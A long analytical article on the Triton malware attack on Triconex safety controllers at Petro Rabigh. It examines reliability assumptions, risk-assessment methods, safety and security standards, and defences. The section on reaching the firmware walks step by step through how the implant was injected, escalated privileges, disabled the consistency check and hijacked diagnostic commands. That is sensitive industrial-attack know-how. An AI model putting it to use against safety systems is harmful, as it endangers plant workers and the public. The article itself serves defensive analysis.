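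The Tricon had a strong reputation for reliability. Schneider Electric advertises that the testing company TÜV Rheinland has certified Triconex systems up to SIL 3. Control Global's *U.S. NRC Certifies Invensys' Triconex Controller Version 10* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved version 10 of the Tricon in April 2012 for duties such as reactor protection. Framatome's *TRICON for Turbine Generator Control*, a nuclear supplier's product page, claims more than a billion hours of operation "without failure on demand". *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010), a document in the commission's files, lists the redundant design under physical security, next to the key switch. Redundancy helps against tampering with a single processor, but Triton's makers wanted to change all three processors.

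### From the workstation to the firmware

The malware on the engineering workstation was disguised as Schneider's log-reading tool. It contained the intruders' own version of TriStation, the network protocol that the engineering software uses to load programs. Schneider had never published this protocol, but CISA thinks the intruders could have worked it out from a similar, documented protocol and from recorded traffic between a workstation and a controller.

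TriStation did not encrypt its traffic or verify who sent a command. Owners could restrict connections to a list of network addresses, but any useful list would have included the workstation, which the intruders already controlled. Owners could also require a password to connect, but Midnight Blue points out that an intruder who could watch the unencrypted traffic would probably get around it.

CISA reconstructed the attack from the code:

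1. The malware checked that the controller was running a valid program and that its key stood at PROGRAM.
2. It loaded a tiny program that wrote a value into the controller's memory, and then read the value back. If the result was wrong, the malware gave up.
3. It added another program to the end of the controller's list, containing an injector and the implant. For this it used a function that loads changes while the controller is running. Replacing the whole control program would have meant stopping it.
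4. The injector waited for a set number of cycles and then tried out parts of the exploit to confirm that this controller had the flaw.
5. It used the flaw to gain the firmware's privileges. It then copied the implant into an empty area of the firmware's memory and disabled the consistency check, which would otherwise have detected the change and stopped the processor.
6. It rerouted one TriStation command, a request for diagnostic data, so that the request reached the implant first. Then it restored the normal privileges.
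7. The malware on the workstation overwrote the injector with a program that does nothing. It could not delete the injector, because deleting a program requires the full download that stops the controller.

Once the implant was in place, an intruder could send it a specially formed diagnostic request from any device on the safety network, telling it to read memory, write to memory, or run code that was already there. This allowed the intruder to change a shutdown limit, or the firmware itself, while the plant was running and the key was set to RUN. The implant passed ordinary diagnostic requests on to the firmware, which answered them as usual.

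The implant existed only in working memory, so a full reset of the controller removed it. Reloading the control program from the workstation did not, according to Midnight Blue, so loading a clean copy would have left the implant in place. Switching off the power would have removed it, but would also have destroyed the evidence. If the processors that staff removed after the June shutdown had held an implant, the loss of power would have erased it before the laboratory tested them.

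Owners also could not easily search for the implant themselves, because virus scanners cannot run on Tricon. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's response team for industrial systems, told them to have data collected from every controller for Schneider to analyse.

### Whether the attack needed a flaw

Triton's exploit was in a component called the injector, which neither Dragos nor Midnight Blue had when they published their early reports. Dragos, which had not received the malware's two external files, wrote in December 2017 that Triton "leverages no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric products". Midnight Blue reached the same view a month later, when it had only the implant and the programs that ran on the workstation.

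SecurityWeek's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day in Schneider Electric Devices* reported that Schneider at first believed its product had no relevant flaw, but then told customers that it did. In April 2018 ICS-CERT revised its analysis so heavily that Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Updates HatMan Attack Report* (2018) called the result close to a complete rewrite. The new version covered the flaw, and CISA's 2019 edition describes how it worked.

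A control program uses system calls to request information that only the firmware has. One call, which reported the state of a firmware feature, took memory addresses from the control program without checking them. A malicious program could therefore make the firmware write a small piece of data into protected memory. During every system call, the firmware saved the processor's current settings, including its privileges, in a predictable place. The injector used the unchecked call to overwrite those saved settings. When the call ended, the processor restored the altered settings, which gave the injector the firmware's privileges.

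ICS-CERT lists the unchecked addresses and the predictable storage location as two vulnerabilities, with severity scores of 9.0 and 7.9 out of 10. CISA describes them as one because the exploit needs both. They affect one processor model, the 3008, with firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved version 10, but that alone does not show that the release it approved was vulnerable.

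The early reports were right that the intruders could deliver code to the controller without exploiting a vulnerability. They could also have disabled the protection this way, because anyone able to load a program while the key was set to PROGRAM could have raised a temperature limit or removed a shutdown rule. Dragos at first thought that Triton did something like this.

The flaw gave the intruders access that would continue after someone next turned the controller's key switch. It also let them make changes outside the control program. Comparing that program with the workstation's copy would not reveal these changes, but it could still have revealed the leftover program that does nothing.

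Staff at Petro Rabigh had left some of the controllers' keys in the PROGRAM position, so the intruders did not have to wait for an engineer to turn them. Schneider argued that the attack would have failed if the plant had followed the company's advice and kept the keys out of that position. This is true of the malware that investigators recovered, which checked the key before loading anything. But engineers have to turn the key to PROGRAM whenever they change the program, and an intruder on their workstation can wait until they do. Keeping the key in another position the rest of the time only shortens the period in which an attack can succeed.

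### Three processors with the same code

The intruders sent their code through the same channel as a legitimate program, so it was meant for all three processors. Altered code passes the vote if it is identical on all three, as does a limit that an engineer has mistyped. This makes it a common-cause failure with β at 100%.

FireEye's investigators found that the August shutdown followed a failed comparison between the processors, according to Security Boulevard's *New Triton Malware Framework Attacks Critical Infrastructure* (2017). NSFOCUS's *ICS Information Security Assurance Framework 8* says that the check concerned the application code on the redundant processors. The three copies were therefore probably not identical at that moment. Each processor has its own memory, so a change that succeeded on two of them and failed on the third would have caused a mismatch.

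CISA found a possible reason in the part of the malware that loads programs. If an attempt to add a program fails, the malware tries again, making up to three attempts in total. When CISA tested this on a Tricon, more than one attempt to write the program caused at least one main processor to fault.

Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano (2018) offer another explanation in *TRITON*, a study by the security company Nozomi Networks. They write that one processor raised a redundancy alarm and that all three then began the safety shutdown. They could not tell whether loading the implant or something the intruders did afterwards had caused the alarm. They thought it likely that the intruders had sent further code, which tried to use an invalid memory address and crashed.

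CISA's explanation is better supported because it is based on a test, while nobody has recovered the additional code that Di Pinto and colleagues think existed. The file dates they list are also consistent with a loading error. The module that adds programs to the controller is dated the morning of 4 August 2017, the day of the shutdown, and the malware's other three protocol modules are dated the day before. If those dates are right, the intruders were using code they had just changed.

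But CISA does not claim that repeated writes caused the shutdown, and its test does not fully explain how they could have. According to Dragos, a Tricon that loses one processor removes it and continues with the other two. For the writes to stop the plant, they would have had to disturb a second processor too, unless a failed code comparison triggers a shutdown even when only one processor differs. The question remains unresolved in the published analyses.

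Schneider said the controllers had worked as designed by shutting the plant down when they detected a potentially dangerous situation. That is partly fair, because the fail-safe design turned the intruders' mistake into a shutdown when it could have become an unnoticed loss of protection. But if the intruders had loaded their code cleanly on all three processors, this check would have given no warning.

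Laboratory work shows that someone could use Triton to make a Tricon act unsafely instead of tripping. CISA repaired the known bugs in the implant and used the repaired version to run its own code on a Tricon. Di Pinto and colleagues connected a Tricon to a compressor that repeatedly inflated and deflated a balloon, then used Triton's functions to change the controller's behaviour so that the balloon overinflated and burst. A balloon is a far simpler process than a refinery, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how hard it would be to cause an accident at a real plant. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), the first edition of the official analysis, had already warned that the malware's makers might have fixed their bugs or might have a working copy that nobody had found.

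### Weaknesses in other safety controllers

The firmware flaw was specific to one Tricon processor model. Newer Tricons use a different type of processor, so the intruders would have had to rewrite the implant for them. CISA did not know whether small adjustments or a different flaw would have worked on other firmware versions.

Midnight Blue notes that Schneider's Trident and Tri-GP safety controllers belong to the same family as the one Triton attacked, and considers every controller that uses TriStation, the open programming protocol, potentially exposed. Di Pinto and colleagues also found two undocumented accounts in older versions of Schneider's engineering software. One opened any password-protected project file with a fixed password hidden in the software, and gave access to a menu that ordinary users could not see. They think the accounts were for customer support, and found no sign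 that Triton used them. Schneider removed the accounts from later versions.

A safety controller from another manufacturer, Honeywell, had similar weaknesses. CISA's *Honeywell Safety Manager* (2022), an advisory based on findings by the security company Forescout, describes four vulnerabilities.

| | Tricon model that Triton attacked | Honeywell Safety Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a program | No authentication | No authentication |
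| Fixed credentials | Hidden accounts in the engineering software | Built-in credentials for the start-up settings, in versions before October 2014 |
| Firmware | A control program could alter it in memory | No digital signature, only insecure checksums |
| Main barrier to changes | Key switch | Key switch |

To exploit the start-up and firmware weaknesses, an attacker needs access to the Honeywell controller's serial connection, which is usually harder to reach than the network. Loading a malicious program requires only the programming protocol and an unlocked key. Honeywell replied that nobody can download a program while the key is locked, and advised customers to monitor its position. So the protection depends on staff keeping the key locked, as it did at Petro Rabigh. The advisory does not address whether code already inside the controller could bypass the key, as Triton's implant did.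 CISA knew of no public exploit for any of the four vulnerabilities.

The Honeywell findings were part of *OT:ICEFALL*, a larger study that Forescout published in 2022. It disclosed 56 vulnerabilities in industrial equipment from ten manufacturers, and Forescout later raised the totals to 61 vulnerabilities and 13 manufacturers. Most of the vulnerabilities came from design choices rather than programming errors. For example, nine involved protocols without any authentication. None of the systems analysed could check a digital signature on a control program before accepting it. Of these systems, 52% turned the control program into machine code, as the Tricon does, which makes it easier for an attacker to run arbitrary instructions. While 62% allowed firmware updates over the network, only 51% required authentication for them.

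Seventy-four percent of the affected product families had some form of security certification. Forescout blames evaluations that are narrow in scope, define security vaguely, and focus on whether functions work. The figure counts only products in which Forescout had found flaws, so it does not show what share of certified products are insecure. Forescout also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells software for monitoring industrial networks.

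The study provides limited evidence about safety controllers because only one of the 20 product entries in its published list, the Honeywell Safety Manager, is a safety instrumented system. The others include ordinary controllers, remote terminal units and engineering software. Dragos and Midnight Blue argue that safety controllers generally have much the same security as ordinary ones, despite being built to a higher hardware standard. The Tricon and the Safety Manager fit that description, but two products are too few to show how common the problem is.

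According to Dragos, many owners put their safety controllers on the same network as the normal control system, because it saves wiring and support costs and lets operators see the safety system's readings on their usual screens. Engineers often log in to that network from their office computers. At such a plant, an intruder who steals an engineer's password can reach the safety controller's programming function directly. Although the safety controller may have its own sensors, processors and valves, an attacker can change both it and the control system through the network they share.

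## Why the reliability figures did not cover deliberate attack

Engineers never intended the probability of failure on demand (PFD) to include attacks. Under the definitions in IEC 61508, a controller that accepts an intruder's program has a systematic failure, because the cause lies in the design and an identical replacement would accept the program too. Engineers can give random hardware failures a rate, but they cannot predict systematic failures accurately enough to do the same, so the standard leaves these out of the calculation. A design change can eliminate the flaw behind one attack, but intruders can then look for another flaw.

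Attacks also undermine the hardware part of the calculation. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, list the assumptions behind reliability models: the plant and its controls change little over time, components fail independently and at random, and the people who work with them are honest. Intruders can change the system and cause several faults at once, for example by making pumps oscillate while the sensors give wrong readings.

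### The assumptions that attackers broke

In the storage-tank example, the probability of failure on demand of 0.0003 depends on the three channels being mostly independent, with common causes accounting for only 5% of failures. Triton's makers sent the same code to all three processors in one download, so common causes accounted for 100% of failures of this kind.

A sensor's failure rate covers only the sensor. At Natanz the sensors worked, but Stuxnet replaced their readings with a recording before the control program could use them. Research on false data injection showed that comparing readings from many sensors can also fail to detect an attack if the attacker alters them consistently. That research studied software that estimates the state of a power grid. Such software has no probability of failure on demand (PFD), but its error check, like a PFD calculation, relies on errors being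 independent.

The reliability figures assumed that demands on a protection system, the dangerous conditions it must respond to, arise independently of whether the system is working. At Natanz, Stuxnet both created the demand and blocked the response to it. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders had broken into both the control system and the safety system. CISA thought it very likely that Triton's makers had developed a second component to attack the control system at the same time, but nobody has found one.

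The reliability figures assumed that self-diagnosis worked, but Triton switched off the check that compared the firmware in memory with the stored original. A diagnostic coverage of 99%, as for the central processor in the overpressure example, measures how well the tests find broken parts. It no longer applies once someone can rewrite the tests. Proof tests have a similar limit because malicious code can leave equipment working normally until the attack begins, as Stuxnet did with the valves.

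In the Aurora attack, no protective component has to fail at all.

### The calculation with an attacker

If the tank's protection is needed once every ten years and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0003, random failures lead to about three overflows in 100,000 years.

If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that an attacker takes control of both the filling and the shutdown system and causes an overflow, attacks would add 100 overflows in 100,000 years. That is about 33 times as many as random failure causes.

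| Protection | PFD | Overflows from random failure, per 100,000 years | From attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 44 | 100 | 144 |
| Two-out-of-three, β = 5% | 0.0003 | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| Hardware ten times more reliable still | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 100 | 100.3 |

Tripling the channels prevents 93% of the overflows when there is no attacker. An attacker reduces that to 28%, and further hardware improvements then achieve almost nothing.

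No data supports the assumed 1-in-1,000 chance. But attacks would cause as many overflows as random failure even if they succeeded only once in 33,000 years. An engineer who ignores attacks is in effect claiming that they are much rarer than that, and nobody has evidence for this.

The calculation also leaves out any other safeguards. Midnight Blue notes that a plant may have blast dampers, enclosures, parts designed to break first, and emergency procedures. If a barrier that the attacker cannot reach stops 99 of every 100 overflows, those caused by attacks and those caused by random failures both become a hundred times rarer, and attacks still outnumber random failures by 33 to one.

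An attacker who disables the protection but leaves the process alone must wait for an ordinary demand. If the tank's protection were disabled for two months, roughly the time between the two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh, the chance of a demand in that period would be about 1 in 60.

### Adding attacks to the risk assessment

Some engineers want to include a figure for attacks in the risk assessments that plants already carry out. One argument for this is legal. Industrial Cyber's *Stop surfing “solution hypes”, and start OT security engineering* points out that regulations often limit how many times a year an accident of a given severity may occur, whatever its cause. A plant that counts only accidental causes therefore has not shown that it meets the limit.

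The usual assessment is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Engineers take each event that could start an accident and multiply its yearly frequency by the probability that all the layers of protection fail. If the sum over all events is above the target, they add a safety function reliable enough to bring it down to the target. They often express the required reliability as a risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

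*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) extended this method to attacks. Its model includes an attacker who breaks into the safety controller directly and one who reaches it through the control system. Because the two systems exchange data, the model does not treat their security failures as independent. The researchers applied it to a test installation at Qatar University, where real controllers run a simulated chemical reactor. An overflow could kill two or more people, so they set a target of at most one in a million years.

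Ordinary LOPA gave a required risk reduction factor of 113. Tantawy and colleagues then assumed a 0.3% probability of a successful direct attack on the safety controller and a 4.3% probability that an attacker who had already taken over the control system could also compromise the safety controller. The required factor rose to 500. Both factors are within SIL 2, so a designer who specified only the SIL could miss the difference. If the probability of a direct attack exceeded about 1 in 149, the reactor would miss its risk target even if the safety hardware never failed.

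These results depend on probabilities that the team chose, based on its own attempts to break into the equipment and a public database of vulnerabilities. For instance, it assumed that an attacker had a 1-in-10 chance of guessing a password. Close to the limit of 1 in 149, changing the direct-attack probability by 0.001 changed the required factor by around 80%. Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed data for such probabilities and the frequency of attacks may be impossible to estimate. They suggest that engineers who are reluctant to estimate this frequency try different values and see how much the result changes.

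The model may also overestimate the protection provided by the other layers, which it treats as independent of both systems. One layer is the operators, who in the model stop nine out of ten overflows by isolating the reactor by hand. An attacker who replays normal readings to the control room, as Stuxnet did, could remove that layer as well.

### The case against an attack rate

*Consequence and Cybersecurity*, by the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, argues that there are no reference statistics for the frequency of cyberattacks. It is unclear what such statistics should count, since a stray virus and a government's attack are very different events. Pumps and valves have failure rates because thousands of similar ones have failed in similar ways. Triton is the only publicly known malware of its kind, and its makers built it for one plant.

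The rate would also change over time. ISASecure, an industry certification body, notes that attackers' resources, skills and motivation have grown significantly over two decades. StJohn-Green and Wetherill add that the risk can change overnight when someone discovers a new vulnerability, and that manufacturers often keep flaws secret until they have a fix. They also criticise attack trees, diagrams that list the steps by which an intruder could succeed, because nobody can show that the list is complete. Tantawy and colleagues calculated some of their probabilities from attack trees.

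Unlike failing valves, attackers also learn, so a plant's past record is a poor guide to what they will do next. The Triton intruders went back to find out how the plant had responded to the shutdown.

One reply is to separate how often attacks occur from how likely they are to succeed. Industrial Cyber's *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World* contrasts the probability of failure on demand (PFD), an unconditional probability of random wear, with conditional probability. The relevant conditional probability here is the chance that the protection fails given that a capable intruder is trying to defeat it. Specialists can learn something about that chance by trying to break in themselves, but if they fail, a better-resourced team might still succeed. How often such intruders will try remains unknown.

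Work on combined methods continues. Lamar University's *Rethinking Industrial Resiliency* describes a version of LOPA for a polyethylene plant. The method uses a model of the stages of an attack and standard severity scores for software vulnerabilities. But a severity score measures how serious a known flaw is, not how often anyone will exploit it. Such a score could not have covered the Tricon's firmware flaw before 2017, because the flaw was not publicly known.

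Some safety engineers have argued that strict safety targets already cover most attacks. In the mailing-list discussion *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, Driscoll (2016) wrote that at failure targets of around one in ten million, accidents can produce anything a human attacker could, "except for coordinated attacks against independent components". Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, replied that Murphy, of Murphy's law, "would have to be very persistent and energetic". Driscoll's target is much stricter than the PFDs of process plants, and his exception covers both Stuxnet's overpressure attack and the scenario that investigators feared at Petro Rabigh.

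The critics are right that nobody can defend a precise attack rate, but leaving attacks out of the calculation amounts to setting their rate to zero, which is harder to defend than almost any estimate. A rough calculation can still show when better hardware has stopped helping, so the limit of 1 in 149 in the reactor study is more useful than the required factor of 500, which implies more precision than the inputs have.

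### Levels of attacker

IEC 62443, a family of standards on the security of industrial control systems, describes the attacker instead of estimating how often one will appear. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* summarises its five security levels. Level 0 requires no protection, and level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial systems, and level 4 covers those with still greater resources and motivation.

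Engineers divide a plant into zones, choose a level for each zone and for the connections between them, and then apply the measures that the standard lists for that level. They can do this without estimating how often attacks will occur. Stopping the makers of Stuxnet or Triton would probably have required level 4. But much more modest measures would have protected some of the devices that intruders damaged at Polish wind and solar farms, because many of them still had their default passwords.

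Choosing a level still requires judging who might attack and how much they want to succeed. The owner of a small wind farm might reasonably have expected only unskilled intruders. An owner also cannot multiply a level by other figures to work out whether a plant meets a legal limit on accidents per year.

PLCnext's *Security levels*, a guide for users of an industrial control platform, compares security levels with safety integrity levels (SILs) but describes them as a qualitative degree of security. The comparison can mislead because SIL 3 includes a numerical limit on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), while security level 3 sets no limit on how often attackers succeed. Security levels are more like IEC 61508's treatment of systematic failures, in which the listed measures become more demanding at each level.

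### Constraints instead of frequencies

Young and Leveson's STPA-Sec, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also does not use an attack rate. It extends an earlier safety analysis method that treats accidents as a failure to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not any component has broken. Fleming writes in *Introduction to STPA‐Sec* that cybersecurity has traditionally dealt with pure software systems rather than those that can change the physical world.

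An analysis of the storage tank would go roughly as follows:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as deaths or a spill.
2. Identify the dangerous states that could lead to them, such as a level above the tank's limit while liquid is still flowing in.
3. Draw the control structure, with the commands each controller or person can give and the information each receives.
4. Look for unsafe commands. A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or too late.
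5. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, by accident or on purpose.

In this example, the most important unsafe case is the safety controller failing to close the shutdown valve when the level is too high. A stuck sensor, a replayed reading or an altered limit in the program could cause this. The analysis then leads to a constraint, for example that no computer that can command the filling may also change the shutdown limit or the reading compared with it. Engineers can check a design against that constraint without knowing who might violate it. Asking the same question at Natanz would have drawn attention to the data link between the main controllers and the pressure controllers, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

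Supporters say the method finds the accident scenarios that older techniques find, and many others in which no component fails. The idea has also spread to general engineering references. *System Security*, from the systems engineering guide SEBoK, lists enforcing constraints on behaviour among the essential characteristics of a secure system.

StJohn-Green and Wetherill reply that top-down analysis helps engineers build a better system but does not deal with the vulnerabilities that people discover during its working life. Engineers still have to find and fix those one by one. The method also does not rank its scenarios by likelihood, so a company with a limited budget needs another way to decide what to fix first.

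Safety and security methods remain difficult to combine. *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026) notes that specialists often apply them separately, and that the results do not naturally form one coherent set of design constraints. A company may therefore discover late in a project that a security requirement conflicts with a safety one.

### What fail-safe design stopped

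The reliability calculation did not account for the attack at Petro Rabigh, but the same engineering tradition produced the shutdown that exposed it. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* quotes a Schneider official who thought the malware would probably have gone unnoticed if the plant had not tripped. According to Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*, the FBI credited the automatic shutdown and the discovery of the malware with keeping the attack from reaching its full capability.

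Designers of safety controllers try to make every failure predictable, so that they know the worst case in advance. This helps against an attack that the controller detects as a fault, but not when the controller accepts the attacker's changes as normal.

| What the attacker does | Effect on a plant whose safe state is shutdown |
|---|---|
| Cuts power to the safety controller or stops all its processors | Shutdown |
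| Leaves the processors with code that does not match | Probable shutdown |
| Loads the same altered program on every processor | No shutdown, and the protection may be gone |
| Replaces dangerous readings with normal ones | No shutdown |

The reactor study illustrates the first row for an ordinary controller. Tantawy and colleagues considered an attack that stops the controller by flooding its web server with requests. They treated the attack as dangerous only if engineers had configured the controller's fail-safe output incorrectly, and they gave that error a probability of 1%.

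Fail-safe design helps much less when equipment must act to reach a safe state, as with emergency cooling or a protective relay. Designers also can't rely on a single safe state to stop an Aurora attack, because disconnecting a generator is normally safe and the damage comes from reconnecting it.

### The cost of forced shutdowns

A system that shuts down whenever something looks wrong gives attackers an easy way to stop production. FireEye, quoted by TechTarget, observed that the Triton intruders could have shut the plant down by issuing a halt command or deliberately loading flawed code. Neither method would have required working control logic, a firmware exploit or much knowledge of the chemical process.

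Petro Rabigh sells about $25 million worth of products a day, so stopping the whole complex for ten days would have interrupted about $250 million in sales. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because only part of the complex seems to have stopped, and an idle plant spends less on raw materials.

Shutdowns can also be dangerous because operators then have to restart the plant. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery happened while operators were restarting a processing unit. On a power grid, disconnecting equipment to protect it can leave customers without electricity. Frequent false trips may also tempt staff to bypass the protection, which would help an attacker who wanted to cause an accident later.

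Staff cannot assume that every unexplained trip is an attack. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a system with two-out-of-three voting that shut down a turbine when only one of its three controllers failed, a fault the voting should have tolerated. At a plant with a history of such trips, staff could easily mistake one caused by an intruder for another fault.

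## What engineers, standards bodies and regulators changed

IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, has required a security risk assessment since its 2016 edition, published a year before intruders tripped the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) describes two new requirements: owners must assess the security vulnerabilities of the safety instrumented system (SIS), and its design must provide "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks".

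According to exida's *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System SIS*, the assessment must describe every device it covers, including the normal control system and anything else connected to the safety instrumented system (SIS). It must also list the threats, including intentional attacks on the hardware and the application programs. An assessment at Petro Rabigh would therefore have had to cover the engineering workstation and its links to the office network.

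The standard doesn't define how much resilience is enough. It refers owners to three other documents. Cusimano and Gale complain that these documents total 479 pages and give no concise guidance. An owner can complete the assessment, choose weak measures and still calculate the same probability of failure on demand (PFD) as before.

### The status of the safety standards

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 has changed little since. The set of documents that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains that edition, with an amendment from 2017. Such a standard binds an owner only if a law, a regulator or a contract relies on it. The British regulator, HSE, uses IEC 61511 as its benchmark for safety instrumented systems, according to Purewal (2017), who was presenting HSE's position.

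One of the three documents is TR84.00.09, *Cybersecurity Related to the Safety Lifecycle*, a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body that also writes standards. The current edition (2024) covers safety-related alarms and interlocks as well as the SIS itself. Bassett (2025), in *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle*, summarises its approach as dealing with security in every phase of a safety system's life. The report is guidance, so operators do not have to follow it.

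Manufacturers of safety controllers mostly work to the broader standard, IEC 61508. Its third edition is close to publication, with voting due to end on 13 November 2026. The scope published by IEC (2026) limits the security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to the IEC 62443 security standards for the rest. In a mailing-list message titled *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, someone involved in the revision predicted that many people would be unhappy with an earlier draft because cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out".

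There is a case for keeping safety and security in separate standards, because attack methods change much faster than a safety standard does. The previous edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. But a buyer could easily misread a SIL 3 certificate, which will remain weak evidence of how well a controller resists an intruder. According to IEC, the second part of the new edition adds requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions. Both matter to an attacker, but the edition's scope suggests that the new requirements address accidental faults.

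### Britain's change of benchmark

Since 2017, HSE inspectors have checked the security of major-hazard sites against an internal guide called OG86. In their October 2025 talk, *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*, HSE specialist inspectors Evans and Buttrick (2025) announced a change in regulatory benchmark, as they called it in the title.

*Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a paper by the British engineering company Capula, dates the change to 1 April 2026 and says it applies to the "Tier 1" major-hazard sites that need enhanced security. Under the new benchmark, an operator should be able to show, for each hazard, which attacks could cause it, what level of security is needed as a result, which controls achieve that level, and where the evidence is. OG86 did not require this complete chain.

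OG86 is certainly being phased out, but the date is less certain. Capula sells security services, and its paper is dated February 2026 but describes the April deadline as already past. In September 2026, HSE's web page still directed operators to OG86 and the 2013 edition of the ISA report. exida's webinar notice from the same month, *OG-0086 is being phased out* (2026), describes the transition as still under way.

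### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation goes further than the safety standards by making protection against tampering a legal condition for selling a machine. It would cover machinery such as a plant's pumps and compressors, but not the protection of a whole chemical process.

Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Where the risks justify it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". The machine must also record interventions in its software, and a log of these and of each new version of the safety software must remain available for five years.

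The word "foreseeable" leaves room for argument. Since Triton, a manufacturer of safety controllers can hardly claim that an attack on its products is unforeseeable, but the same attack on a packaging machine might still count as unforeseeable. The regulation provides for the five-year log only so that a manufacturer can prove compliance when an authority asks, so nobody has to monitor it for signs of an intrusion.

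Most of these duties fall on manufacturers. An operator who substantially modifies a machine also takes them on, according to *EU Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz.

A new European standard, EN 50742, is meant to give manufacturers a recognised way to comply. The European Commission had asked for standards on this subject by 20 January 2026, but according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the text was still in its final vote as of 5 October 2026. The standard lets manufacturers choose between its own method, which rates the exposure of each safety function on a scale from 0 to 3, and the existing IEC 62443 standards. If a safety control system detects that someone has altered its data, the machine must go to a safe state, so an attacker could stop production by altering the data.

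With the standard late, several trade associations asked in January 2026 for the security provisions to be postponed, in CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026). According to IBF Solutions, they wanted a new date of 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. The Machinery Regulation as a whole has kept its start date, according to a note for the Northern Ireland Assembly on an amendment adopted later in 2026.

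| Text | Status in early October 2026 | What a plant operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | 2016 edition, amended 2017 | Assess the security of the SIS and design it to resist the risks found |
| ISA TR84.00.09 | 2024 edition current | Nothing, as it is guidance |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote ends in November | Nothing yet |
| HSE's inspection benchmark | Moving from OG86 to IEC 62443 | At sites needing enhanced security, trace each hazard to attacks, controls and evidence |
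| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Meet the manufacturer's duties after substantially modifying a machine |

### Keys, networks and one-way links

After Triton, the manufacturer's advice for the Tricon controller began with measures its manuals already recommended. According to ICS-CERT, owners were advised to keep controllers in locked cabinets, never leave the key in the PROGRAM position, and set operator screens to display an alarm whenever the key is in that position.

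A key-position alarm is useful only if someone responds to it, and operators at Petro Rabigh reportedly cleared theirs every day. A plant could make the alarm more useful by checking each one against a list of approved program changes. If the alarm gets the key's position from the controller, malicious firmware could report the wrong position. A switch that physically disconnected the programming cable would be more secure than one whose position the firmware interprets. Neither the alarm nor the physical switch helps while an engineer makes a legitimate change from a compromised workstation.

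The same advice calls for an isolated safety network, with engineering workstations connected to nothing else and every disc or USB drive scanned before use. Isolation is hard to maintain because the data is useful outside the safety network. Allen, in a conference paper for chemical engineers, says plants increasingly connect safety controllers to wider networks and data servers to analyse the process and reduce unwanted trips. Each connection needs a firewall, and at Petro Rabigh the firewalls were badly configured. Remote maintenance is safer over an encrypted connection than an open one, but ICS-CERT warns that the encrypted connection is only as secure as the devices at its ends.

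A one-way link, also called a data diode, lets data out of a plant without relying on firewall rules. It is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant end and a receiver at the office end. Nothing at the office end can send light back, so no command can enter the plant through the link, whatever passwords an intruder has. The Triton intruders reached the engineering workstation through the historian, a data server. A one-way link between the control network and the historian would probably have blocked that route.

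A data diode lets data leave the plant but not enter it, so the plant cannot receive updates or remote help over that link. Staff then carry updates in on laptops and USB drives, and Langner thinks Stuxnet entered Natanz with contractors in much the same way. A single two-way connection, perhaps installed for a weekend's maintenance and forgotten, also bypasses the diode.

### Watching for changed programs

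The program in a safety controller may go years without a change, so a new download stands out. Staff can look for one by regularly comparing the controller's program with a reference copy stored offline, or by installing a device that monitors the safety network and records every programming command. The second method works even when an intruder controls the workstation, provided the device is separate from it.

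Comparing controller programs would have missed Triton's implant because it was in the firmware. Network monitoring could have recorded the download that delivered the implant, but only after it happened, and someone would still have had to question why an engineer was reprogramming a controller at that hour.

### Signed programs

Digital signatures can stop a controller from accepting a program from an unknown source. The engineer's software uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the program, and the controller checks the signature with a matching public key before loading the program. Changing a single instruction makes the signature invalid. With this check in place, an intruder who connected a laptop to the safety network could not load code by imitating the manufacturer's protocol.

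The protection fails if the intruder controls the workstation where the secret key or certificate is stored, because the controller will accept whatever that workstation signs. The Triton intruders had this kind of control. An owner can move the key to a separate device and require a second engineer to approve each signature. That helps, but if the second engineer reads the program on the compromised workstation, it may display the genuine version while submitting another for signing. The reviewer needs an independent computer and enough time to check the program properly.

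The draft of EN 50742 includes secure boot, in which a machine starts only software that its manufacturer has signed. A check at start-up would not have caught Triton's change to the firmware, because Triton made it in working memory while the controller was running. Signature checks also have to be switched on, and at the Polish wind and solar farms they were not.

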